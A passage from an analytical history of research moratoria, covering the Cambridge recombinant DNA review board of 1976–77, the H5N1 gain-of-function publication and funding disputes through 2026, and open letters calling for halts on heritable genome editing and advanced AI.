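The council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH issued the Guidelines, and its second on 7 July. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that high-school students sang "This Land Is Your Land" at the first hearing before the professors and deans testified. Picketers outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", according to Cambridge Day, a local news outlet. When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered in probabilities, and their answers were poorly received.

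The opponents included serious scientists. The Harvard Crimson's *Keeping Science Accountable* lists the biologists George Wald, Jonathan Beckwith and Richard Lewontin of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT. One councillor, Saundra Graham, reasoned that scientists must be greatly divided if politicians, who were "known to make crazy decisions", now had to settle the matter. Her inference was sensible, because a councillor with no training in biology could see that people who understood the question disagreed, even though she could not check for herself whether gut bacteria would pass on a foreign gene.

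Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most crowded cities. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if this were happening in his home town of Brookline, and the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position. The question about location exposed a gap in the Guidelines, which set requirements for the inside of a laboratory but none for its surroundings. The same P3 laboratory would be acceptable in a desert or on a street with a daycare centre. Critics had warned that the exhaust from Harvard's laboratory would blow towards a daycare centre.

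The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Scheffler says the halt covered all recombinant DNA work in the city. The narrower account is more likely to be right, because Science for the People wanted a wider halt and complained at the time that lower-level experiments were continuing at both universities. It argued that the NIH had ranked those experiments as less dangerous without measuring anything, and that they lacked the physical barriers that might contain a mistake. It also objected that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides at both hearings.

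The pause relied on "good faith." Time's *Doomsday* says that Harvard and MIT agreed to stop at the council's request, so the council did not have to test its power to compel them. But Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that many people took the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission that the work was dangerous. If that reaction is common, a laboratory that pauses as a precaution will find it harder to persuade people later that it should resume.

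### A board without advocates

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. A letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), gives his reasons for choosing its members. Some had suggested a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan rejected this because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. He rejected that too, because disagreement among such people had brought the matter to the city, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable scientists without settled views. He also worried about letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them.

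He chose residents instead, including a former councillor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a local hospital, a public health nurse, a physician certified in infectious diseases, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. None did biological research, but the dispute was largely about whether an escaped organism would spread and make people ill, and the infectious disease physician may have known more about that than many molecular biologists did. At least one member also had prior views. Scheffler describes Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University as aligned with Science for the People.

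Accounts differ on how many people served on the board. Science for the People reported nine appointments, Time counted eight members, and Cambridge Day says seven. Sullivan lists nine members, with the city's health commissioner as chair, even though the board was supposed to advise the commissioner. By January 1977 Hayes was chairing a board of eight, so the commissioner had probably stepped aside.

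Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health in the city. The members could hire consultants, demand plans of the laboratories, obtain reports from the universities' biohazard committees and take questions from residents. They met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson reported 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation, which is more time than most voters or legislators ever spend on a technical question.

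### The verdict

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH Guidelines, with some additions. Anyone working at P3 would have to use at least an EK-2 system, and laboratories would have to monitor their researchers' health. The board ruled out experiments too dangerous for P3 and EK-2 together.

*DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report on the meeting at which the board presented its findings, describes the argument over the EK-2 rule. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule strict enough for P4 experiments and believed that none of the NIH's other 12 research sites had to follow it. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule would add a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The board had taken the rule, its main addition,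 from a study by experts at the University of Michigan, and had a reason for it that an opponent could examine.

Its reasoning about lay judgement had more to do with interests than with knowledge. In passages that Scheffler quotes, the members said that nobody should leave the weighing of risks and benefits to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They claimed that their broad membership had protected them from an "empathy factor", meaning worry that the universities would lose money or good researchers. They said such worries never came up in their deliberations.

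The board's indifference to lost funds and departing researchers is an odd thing to count as a strength. Both are real harms of a halt, and a panel that ignores them may ask for too much caution. Yet scientists with grants at stake could hardly have weighed those harms neutrally either, and the universities had every chance to raise them with the council. The board's indifference is easier to defend when the board is only one part of the process and someone else presents those harms.

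Scheffler says that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". According to The Economist's *One city's concern*, the board concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages of the experiments were properly known. Taken literally, the standard should then have led to a ban, but it did not. The members seem to have decided that, with enough barriers between the bacteria and the city, they did not need to know exactly how dangerous the bacteria were. The scientists at Asilomar had reached much the same position two years earlier.

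The council had already extended the moratorium by three months. It now added 30 days, which affected only MIT because Harvard's laboratory was still under construction. On 7 February 1977 it wrote the recommendations into law, ending a halt that had lasted seven months. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, but the council rejected it. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that he then joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance and filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it. The ordinance made the NIH Guidelines binding in Cambridge regardless of who funded the work, banned P4 research, and created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the laboratories.

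Ackermann, who steered the ordinance through, said that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. This is the problem of λ again, and some Harvard researchers did look for laboratory space elsewhere. Driving the work away helped the city if the main danger to residents was a leak nearby, but it helped very little if Branton was right that an escaped organism would concern the whole world.

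### Demagogy and citizen judgement

Time wrote that Vellucci used the controversy to "badger his old foe, Harvard". He gave his critics plenty of material when he warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory and, on another occasion, said that the universities were big and needed constant pressure. A group called the Safety for Cambridge Residents Committee wrote to a newspaper that death in a nuclear accident would at least be swift. Much of this was demagogy, and some of it was calculated. The head of a biotechnology company said that in 1982 Vellucci told him privately that he would "roast" the firm at a public hearing but wanted it in the city.

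These grounds are not enough to dismiss the whole episode, because the mayor lost. The board heard the evidence, rejected the ban he wanted and persuaded the council to do the same. But there might have been no board without him. Before he took up the issue, the city manager had seen no need to get involved because nobody had raised a health concern.

Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement" even though it decided against him, and Meselson praised it too. Praise from the losing side is better evidence of a fair process than praise from the winners. Singer, whose side had won, said the report must surely quiet doubts about whether lay people could handle complex technical questions.

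That conclusion is too strong to draw from one panel of eight, which an official had chosen carefully and which heard rival experts from two of the world's best universities. The extra caution also restricted scientists' work. David Baltimore, by then a Nobel laureate, complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade work that the NIH allowed. George Church, who was working with Gilbert at the time, thinks almost everyone worried about accidents and hardly anyone considered deliberate misuse. The board had set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its charge. A better-informed public would not have brought those issues in, because the people who framed the question had left them out.

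### Sixteen bills and no law

Congress argued about who the rules should cover. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held hearings in April 1975, two months after Asilomar. On 22 July 1976 he and Senator Jacob Javits wrote to the President about applying the Guidelines to other federal agencies and to private companies. In a note to Fredrickson the same day, Kennedy (1976) congratulated the NIH on involving people from outside medical research and said his subcommittee would take whatever action was necessary. An interagency committee recommended legislation in March 1977, and Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers introduced the administration's bill.

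That month a law seemed certain, and people were arguing only about what it would contain. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan describes a forum at the National Academy of Sciences where protesters sang "We Shall Not Be Cloned" and Vellucci came to complain that nobody had invited him. Two bills were already before Congress, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Singer herself wanted enforceable rules for research done without federal funds, which the NIH had no authority to police. Critics of the research told the U.S. House of Representatives that scientists could hardly trust themselves to be "altruistic" about their own work.

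A breach of the Guidelines seemed to prove the critics' point. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), copied the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Colleagues had relayed news of the plasmid's status by telephone, and Cook-Deegan thinks Ullrich honestly mistook approval for certification. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. When the laboratory announced its success in May, its directors did not mention the breach. The public learned of it in September from a reporter for *Science*, and the Senate held hearings in November.

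The case raises doubts about both the enforcement of the rules and the rules themselves. The university kept quiet, a journalist did the checking, and two decades later a federal judge questioned the findings of the official investigations. The plasmid that Ullrich was not supposed to use was also safer than its replacement, so following the rules exactly would have been riskier.

No bill passed, partly because of new evidence. Studies suggested that bacteria carrying foreign DNA usually lost out to their unmodified relatives, and that similar combinations of genes could arise in nature. Specialists in infectious disease agreed almost unanimously that the laboratory strain K-12 could not settle in a normal gut or be made infectious by adding a bit of foreign DNA. Scientists who had raised the alarm now called their own fears exaggerated. Researchers also lobbied hard against the bills, and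 committees competed for control of the subject.

Of these, only the evidence counts as a public reason. It is difficult to say how much it influenced Congress, because the legislation died in committee and Congress never had to explain why. Cambridge's council, by contrast, could cite a report when it let the research go ahead. The legislation's failure also left private laboratories outside the Guidelines, a gap that Kennedy, Javits and Singer had all wanted to close.

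The NIH did have to justify its decision publicly when it relaxed the Guidelines. In December 1977 it held a public meeting on the proposed changes, and Carlson and Goldhaber (1977) report in *Recombinant DNA* that it drew an overflow crowd. The revision took until the end of 1978 and lowered the containment required for many experiments. The 1974 letter had asked for the hazards to be evaluated, and the evidence from 1977 and 1978 was the first real progress on that.

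### Why companies came to want local rules

Cambridge's Biohazards Committee took advice from former members of the review board in December 1977 (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*), but by 1979 it had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce anything. The council had also accidentally repealed the entire ordinance in 1978. The mistake was discovered in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company looking for a site, wrote to ask about the rules.

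Biogen then worked with the city to bring the ordinance back. Scheffler found the reason in the company's internal papers, where an executive in Geneva wrote that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere in the United States, but that in Cambridge "the battle [...] has been fought", whereas the surrounding towns were unpredictable. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It refused an annual public review of its permit because the city might then shut down a plant that had cost millions of dollars. The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981, with Vellucci the only dissenter.

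Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried to settle in Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, where one alderman asked how people in Somerville should feel about something that had frightened the scientists themselves five years earlier. The firm withdrew when the city began to consider a ban. It then met organised opposition in Boston, and in 1982 it settled in Cambridge, which already had rules.

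Banks also cared whether a firm had its approvals and asked the Biohazards Committee for proof, since a laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to anything else. By the 1990s an industry association was offering towns a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's, and by 2024 about ninety communities around Boston had their own rules.

But Biogen might have come to Cambridge under almost any rules, because its advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT. In California, Genentech and Cetus chose sites where they expected less regulation. The Massachusetts firms valued knowing what they could do and that the rules would not change, and the Genetics Institute did not wait for Somerville to decide. A moratorium with no clear end does not give firms that certainty.

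The review found problems that the experts had missed. When Biogen applied in 1980, board members discovered that much of the neighbourhood sat above wooden sewers that were more than a century old and known for leaking into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste on site. Two years later, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president went out to sample the drains.

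Cambridge had explained its restrictions in public, although Massachusetts law did not require it to. In the 1980s a consulting firm challenged a different Cambridge health rule, which barred the firm from testing chemical weapons agents for the Defense Department. The state's highest court upheld the rule and found that local health authorities did not have to state their reasons for such regulations.

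## Influenza research and evidence too dangerous to publish, 2011 to 2026

In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave important details out of two influenza papers, because readers might use those details to make a dangerous virus. An outsider who wanted to check the board's judgement would have needed the same details. The Cambridge review board had not faced this problem, because it could demand plans of the laboratories and the biologists who appeared before it were arguing about published science.

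### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a type of influenza that mostly infects birds. People rarely catch it and hardly ever pass it on, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Health officials feared it would evolve to spread between people as ordinary flu does. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether that was possible. Each made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as humans do. The NIH helped fund the work.

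Biologists call this gain-of-function research. The U.S. government (2014) applies the term to any modification that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity, which includes much harmless laboratory work. The dispute is about the small part of this research that makes a dangerous pathogen more infectious or more deadly. Supporters say that people who monitor wild birds need to know which mutations to look for, and that vaccine makers could start earlier. Critics reply that a leak or theft could cause the pandemic the research is meant to prevent, with a virus that nature might never have produced.

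### The board's advice and its reversal

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is an independent committee that advises the Department of Health and Human Services on research that someone could misuse. In October 2011, the government asked it to examine both manuscripts. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the board's advice public on 20 December. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. It also asked the researchers to say more about the purpose of the work and how they protected their staff and the public. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that the advice was not binding and that board members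 called it the first of its kind.

NIH (2012) repeated the reason in January, saying that publishing the details could help someone who wished to do harm. Like the biologists' letter of 1974, this was a claim about what might happen. Readers in 1974, however, could follow every step of the argument about gut bacteria. In 2011 the two teams, the board, some officials, and the journals' editors and reviewers could read the papers, but most other flu researchers had to take the conclusion on trust, as did foreign governments and the public.

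The researchers reluctantly accepted the cuts on condition that the government create a way for legitimate scientists to get the details, according to Canadian Poultry's *Scientists Behind Lab Bred Bird Flu Suspend Research For 60 Days*. Officials promised to do so. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012) reproduces that promise alongside a complaint from the World Health Organization (WHO) that the research could undermine its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under that agreement, countries share flu virus samples and expect a share of the benefits, such as vaccines, in return. A country that had shared samples might now need the US government's permission to read what foreign scientists had learned from them.

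On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board examined revised versions of the papers (NSABB, 2012). This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations might help people watching for a pandemic. The NIH's director accepted the advice in April in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

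Some of the change came from better information. At the end of February, Fouchier had explained publicly that ferrets which caught his virus through the air did not die of it. For two months people had been debating a virus they believed was both airborne and lethal, and hardly anyone outside the review could correct them.

Meanwhile, the plan to share the details only with selected experts had run into trouble. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* lists American and Dutch export rules among the obstacles. By the spring, the practical choice was probably between publishing the details openly and letting hardly anyone see them. Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directs CIDRAP, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result it reached.

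### Sixty days that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were under review, Fouchier, Kawaoka and nearly three dozen colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some of their work. *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), a *Nature* press release reprinted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes the scope. The researchers would do no research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and no experiments with the viruses already known to spread between ferrets. They could continue to study strains found in nature.

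The signatories said that scientists needed to clearly explain the benefits of this research and the measures they took to limit its risks. Lab Manager's *Scientists voluntarily pause controversial research* quotes a second reason, that governments and organisations needed time to find the best solutions. The signatories proposed an international forum to discuss both matters.

The pause was due to end on 20 March, nine days before the NSABB met again, with no other condition for ending it. The argument was still unresolved on that date, and the researchers extended the pause without setting a new end date. By October they wanted to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, explained that the extension was meant to allow time for reviews of laboratory safety and security, so ending the pause now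 depended on those reviews. Some countries had finished them and others were close.

The reviews disagreed about how much containment the research needed. According to Fouchier and colleagues, a Dutch commission on genetic modification told its government that an enhanced level 3 laboratory was still adequate for the Rotterdam experiments. The Public Health Agency of Canada, however, had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people required level 4, the highest level of physical containment. If a ferret virus is likely to behave the same way in people, the two bodies reached different conclusions on nearly the same question.

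The pause ended in January 2013. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others, almost as the October article had said. They said that scientists whose governments had not yet set conditions, including those with American funding, should keep waiting. The researchers needed official permission to restart, but they had called the pause themselves and decided when it had achieved its purpose.

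### The funding pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. (An HHS page dates the White House's announcement to 16 October.) The pause covered studies expected to make these viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air among mammals. Officials also asked scientists who were already funded to stop this work voluntarily, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the halt "really excellent news".

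That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Both accidents happened in federal laboratories with trained staff, so although neither involved gain-of-function research, they were relevant public evidence about how often careful institutions make mistakes.

The government's published purpose was to assess the risks and benefits and then write a new federal policy. Two years earlier, the flu researchers had said they wanted time to explain the benefits of work they had already judged important, so they probably didn't expect to conclude that it should stop. The government's assessment could in principle have ended in a permanent ban, which made it a better reason for a halt. The researchers also said that governments needed time, which is closer to the government's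 reason, but they left it to others to decide whether the work should continue.

The government was hardly neutral either, since the NIH had funded the H5N1 work. But it asked the NSABB for recommendations and the National Research Council for public consultations, and it commissioned Gryphon Scientific to analyze the risks and benefits. Gryphon's published analysis, more than a thousand pages long, compared the dangers of altered viruses with those of natural strains.

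The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* noted that the pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. Anybody could check whether that had happened, but the condition set no standard for the policy and no deadline. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015. They finished in December 2017, when HHS introduced a review process for research on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and the NIH lifted the pause after three years and two months.

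Under the new process, a panel inside HHS examined the riskiest proposals before the department decided on funding. The government had spent three years consulting people about the rules, but HHS did not name the panel's members or publish its deliberations. In February 2019 a reporter at *Science* revealed that the panel had approved experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories the previous year.

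### The order of May 2025

In 2024, the White House's science policy office, OSTP, issued a replacement for the 2017 rules that combined several older policies. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump ordered the office on 5 May to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also called for an immediate end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries, and a suspension of other such work.

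The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gives its reasons in its opening lines. According to the order, the research could cause widespread death, damage the public health system and weaken the economy and national security. The order then accuses the Biden administration of lax oversight. Opponents can use public records to dispute that accusation, but the danger is harder to discuss because the order's statement of purpose doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are.

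The NIH acted on the order in notices issued in May and June 2025. In a passage quoted on the University of Maine's *Research compliance* page, it said it would terminate projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in place. That policy was due in early September 2025 but did not come out until 20 July 2026.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned part of the suspension into a permanent ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent easier to transmit or recreating an extinct one, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". If research has only the potential to achieve one of these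 outcomes, a new independent body must review it to confirm that it falls outside the ban.

Officials justify the ban by saying that in some cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere under any circumstances. They cite no study of either the benefits or the risks. Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. They seem to do this while deciding whether the ban covers the project, so a virologist may not be able to tell from the seven outcomes alone whether her experiment is forbidden.

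SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) says that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would make the rules harder to follow. The American Society for Microbiology opposed the policy on broader grounds. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects, prevents and treats illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director said the policy fulfilled his promise of strong and transparent oversight.

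The suspension of potentially dangerous work continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. One section of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 120, so the deadline is either January 2027 or mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, and gives the government 90 days, or until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. The policy sets no condition for ending the ban itself, although officials must review the whole policy at least every four years.

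Both the order and the policy work through federal funding, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded research would require new legislation. A company that needs no grants could therefore continue an experiment that a university has to abandon, so λ, the share of the benefit lost because others carry on, may be substantial. The policy also exempts most purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, and calls for an interagency group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

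### Judging what outsiders cannot read

People who have not seen the evidence for a restriction cannot assess or dispute the case for it, and can only decide whether to trust those who have. They cannot tell whether an official who withholds evidence has a weak case or a strong one that is too dangerous to publish, because an official would refuse to show either. Secrecy can also preserve honest mistakes, as it did with the supposedly lethal ferret virus. People may die if secrecy keeps useful findings from doctors and those tracking outbreaks. The science writer Carl Zimmer raised this possibility at the time in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*.

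A good defense of the NSABB's first decision is that the board could withhold the details in December and release them in June, but couldn't have withdrawn them once they were published. That is a reason to withhold first when the evidence is uncertain. However, it justifies only a delay, and it becomes less convincing the longer the delay lasts, especially if other laboratories can find the same mutations themselves.

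The usual substitute for public scrutiny is review by experts who are allowed to see everything. The NSABB was such a panel, and it changed its mind after seeing more information. But its members disagreed after reading the same paper, so giving experts access does not guarantee that they will agree on an answer for the public to accept. Their disagreement is still useful to outsiders, who can infer from the 12 to 6 vote that the case was close, much as a Cambridge councillor had inferred from the quarrel among biologists that the question was open. A panel can publish its votes and its dissenters' reasons without revealing how to make a virus. Osterholm complained about the choice of agenda and speakers, which a panel could also publish. Closed-door explanations to elected representatives, which Lazar proposes for military secrets, would add people whom voters can remove.

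Officials can also publish their reasoning and withhold only the method, because much of the case for a halt does not depend on laboratory details. In January 2012, an outsider could estimate H, the size of the harm in the earlier sum, from past pandemics, and could at least roughly estimate the losses from delaying research. Only Δp, the cut in the chance of disaster, relied heavily on the withheld pages, because it depended on how easily a reader could repeat the work. A board can still give a range for Δp and say whether it is considering a state weapons programme, a trained virologist or an amateur. The Gryphon analysis suggests that much can be said about the dangers of a virus without explaining how to build it. National security also did not require letting the public believe for two months that the ferrets had died.

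The third reply is that people can judge the decision later. Both H5N1 papers came out within months, so any virologist can now read them and judge the board's original advice. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) collects the official statements from those months, which lets readers compare the reasons with the papers. No attack based on the papers has come to light, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the board was wrong to worry.

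The government has been slower and less orderly in disclosing its own deliberations. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act for emails about coronavirus experiments proposed for Wuhan. In the group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, a geneticist who opposes gain-of-function research says the documents reveal why past policies failed. He may be right, but when disclosure depends on lawsuits, critics patient enough to sue get to interpret the record first. The 2026 policy requires the new review body to publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. The body must also provide its members' names, although the policy does not specify to whom.

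How much to disclose later depends on how long the information stays dangerous. A developer who withholds software flaws found by an AI model can expect to publish most of them once users have installed the fixes. A method for making a virus more contagious may remain dangerous for decades, so a promise to publish everything eventually would be of little use. A promise to release the minutes, votes and risk estimates by a set date would be more useful.

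## Open letters asking for a halt: genome editing and AI, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, scientists and campaigners have repeatedly asked for halts to heritable genome editing and to the building of more capable AI. Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. Unlike the influenza researchers who paused their own experiments in 2012, people who sign an open letter are often asking others to stop, and they usually have no power to make them. The requests differ most in what would end the halt.

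| Call | Addressed to | What should stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome editing summit, December 2015 | Researchers and doctors everywhere | Clinical use of heritable editing | Answers on safety and effectiveness, plus broad societal consensus |
| Commentary in *Nature*, March 2019 | National governments | The same | About five years, after which each country decides under set conditions |
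| Three cell and gene therapy organisations, May 2025 | Governments, regulators and funders | The same | Ten years |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | AI developers, then governments if developers refuse | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, spent writing shared safety rules |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody by name | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, plus strong public buy-in |
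| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The U.S. government | Nothing yet | None stated |

### Safety plus consensus

CRISPR–Cas9, a tool that biologists adapted from a bacterial immune system, made heritable editing a practical question. A short strand of RNA guides the Cas9 protein to a matching stretch of DNA, which Cas9 cuts. The researcher then uses the cell's repair process to change the sequence. CRISPR made the work much cheaper and easier because researchers only had to make a new strand of RNA for each target, instead of the new protein that earlier tools needed.

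Eighteen people met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss the risks of genome editing, as Guttinger (2017) recounts in *Trust in Science*. That spring, papers in *Science* and *Nature* asked scientists not to use it on embryos, eggs or sperm in the clinic. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had led the 1974 letter, were among those who signed the *Science* paper. In December, almost 500 researchers and others attended a summit in Washington. Its twelve-member organising committee, chaired by Baltimore, published its conclusions in *On Human Gene Editing* (2015).

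The committee worried about edits in the wrong place and edits that reach only some of an embryo's cells. Even an accurate edit might do harm in combination with other genes or in a different environment. The committee also feared that parents or governments might use "enhancements" coercively or in ways that widened inequality. Altered genes would be hard to remove from the population once people had begun passing them on. This resembles the 1974 argument that bacteria could not be recovered once they had spread, though altered genes would spread more slowly.

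The committee therefore called clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and effectiveness issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". It judged that no proposed use yet met these criteria. Laboratory work on embryos could continue, provided nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

The 1974 letter had no comparable requirement for consensus. The requirement nominally gave the public a veto, which is more than the critics at Asilomar had asked for. But the committee didn't specify whose consensus it meant. It observed that all nations share the human genome and that each nation has authority to regulate work within its borders. It proposed an international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities and faith leaders, but didn't give it the power to declare that a consensus existed.

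### A ban as a way to earn trust

Guttinger argues that the 2015 ban was partly meant to build trust. By holding back their own work, scientists would show the public that they behaved responsibly and that outside regulation was unnecessary. He asks whether the ban could provide, as promised, a safe way to find out whether the technique was safe, and leaves aside whether the scientists were sincere.

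To do that, researchers have to be able to study something without using it. Guttinger's example is the old ban on electronic devices during take-off and landing. Manufacturers could learn whether the ban was necessary without endangering anyone, by testing for interference in aircraft with no passengers on board. At Asilomar, scientists separated study from use in a similar way. They first contained the bacteria, then experimented inside the containment to learn how dangerous the bacteria were. Guttinger thinks the containment worked, though he notes that some scientists still dispute whether the experiments could settle the question.

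An edited embryo is easy to contain, since it can't survive outside the laboratory or pass on its DNA unless someone implants it. Researchers can also check fairly quickly whether Cas9 cut the DNA in the right place. But to learn whether a change causes illness at forty, they would have to let an edited person reach forty, and the ban forbids that experiment. Experiments on mice and studies of embryos beyond the usual 14-day limit would help, but regulators do not approve a new drug on animal evidence alone. Guttinger concludes that the "prudent" path was less safe than scientists had made it sound, and so a poor way to earn trust.

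This shows that nobody could rule out harm before the first births. The 2015 safety condition may still have been possible to meet, because the committee asked for an "appropriate understanding and balancing" of risks and benefits, and doctors balance risks they don't fully understand in every first human trial. But an edited child, unlike a trial patient, cannot consent. Scientists could have kept the ban and said this openly, making a smaller promise that they could keep.

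### From a warning to a fixed term

In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit, news broke that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had implanted edited embryos and that twins had been born. He Jiankui said he had tried to make the twins resistant to HIV. Some scientists had known about the work and not tried to stop it, according to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*.

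The following March, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and Eric Lander and Françoise Baylis, who had both served on the 2015 committee. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), the group was acknowledging that earlier warnings had not been clear or emphatic enough.

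The signatories asked governments to pledge voluntarily to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, which Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* put at about five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion, evaluated the proposal openly and established a consensus among its own people. This settled whose consensus counted, but it also let one country approve a change whose carriers might later live anywhere. The signatories asked only that such a country proceed openly and with respect for the opinions of humankind.

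The NIH's director, Francis Collins, wanted the moratorium to start immediately, as Axios reported in *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019). Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer and a member of the 2015 committee, did not sign. She said a moratorium would do little to stop such work and might push scientists to hide it, according to Advisory Board (2019). Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, were just as doubtful about treaties and national laws. They instead wanted researchers and clinicians to develop an "informed adaptive consensus", backed by indirect levers of regulation. Those levers would have to provide most of the restraint, because He Jiankui had gone ahead despite the consensus that scientists announced in 2015.

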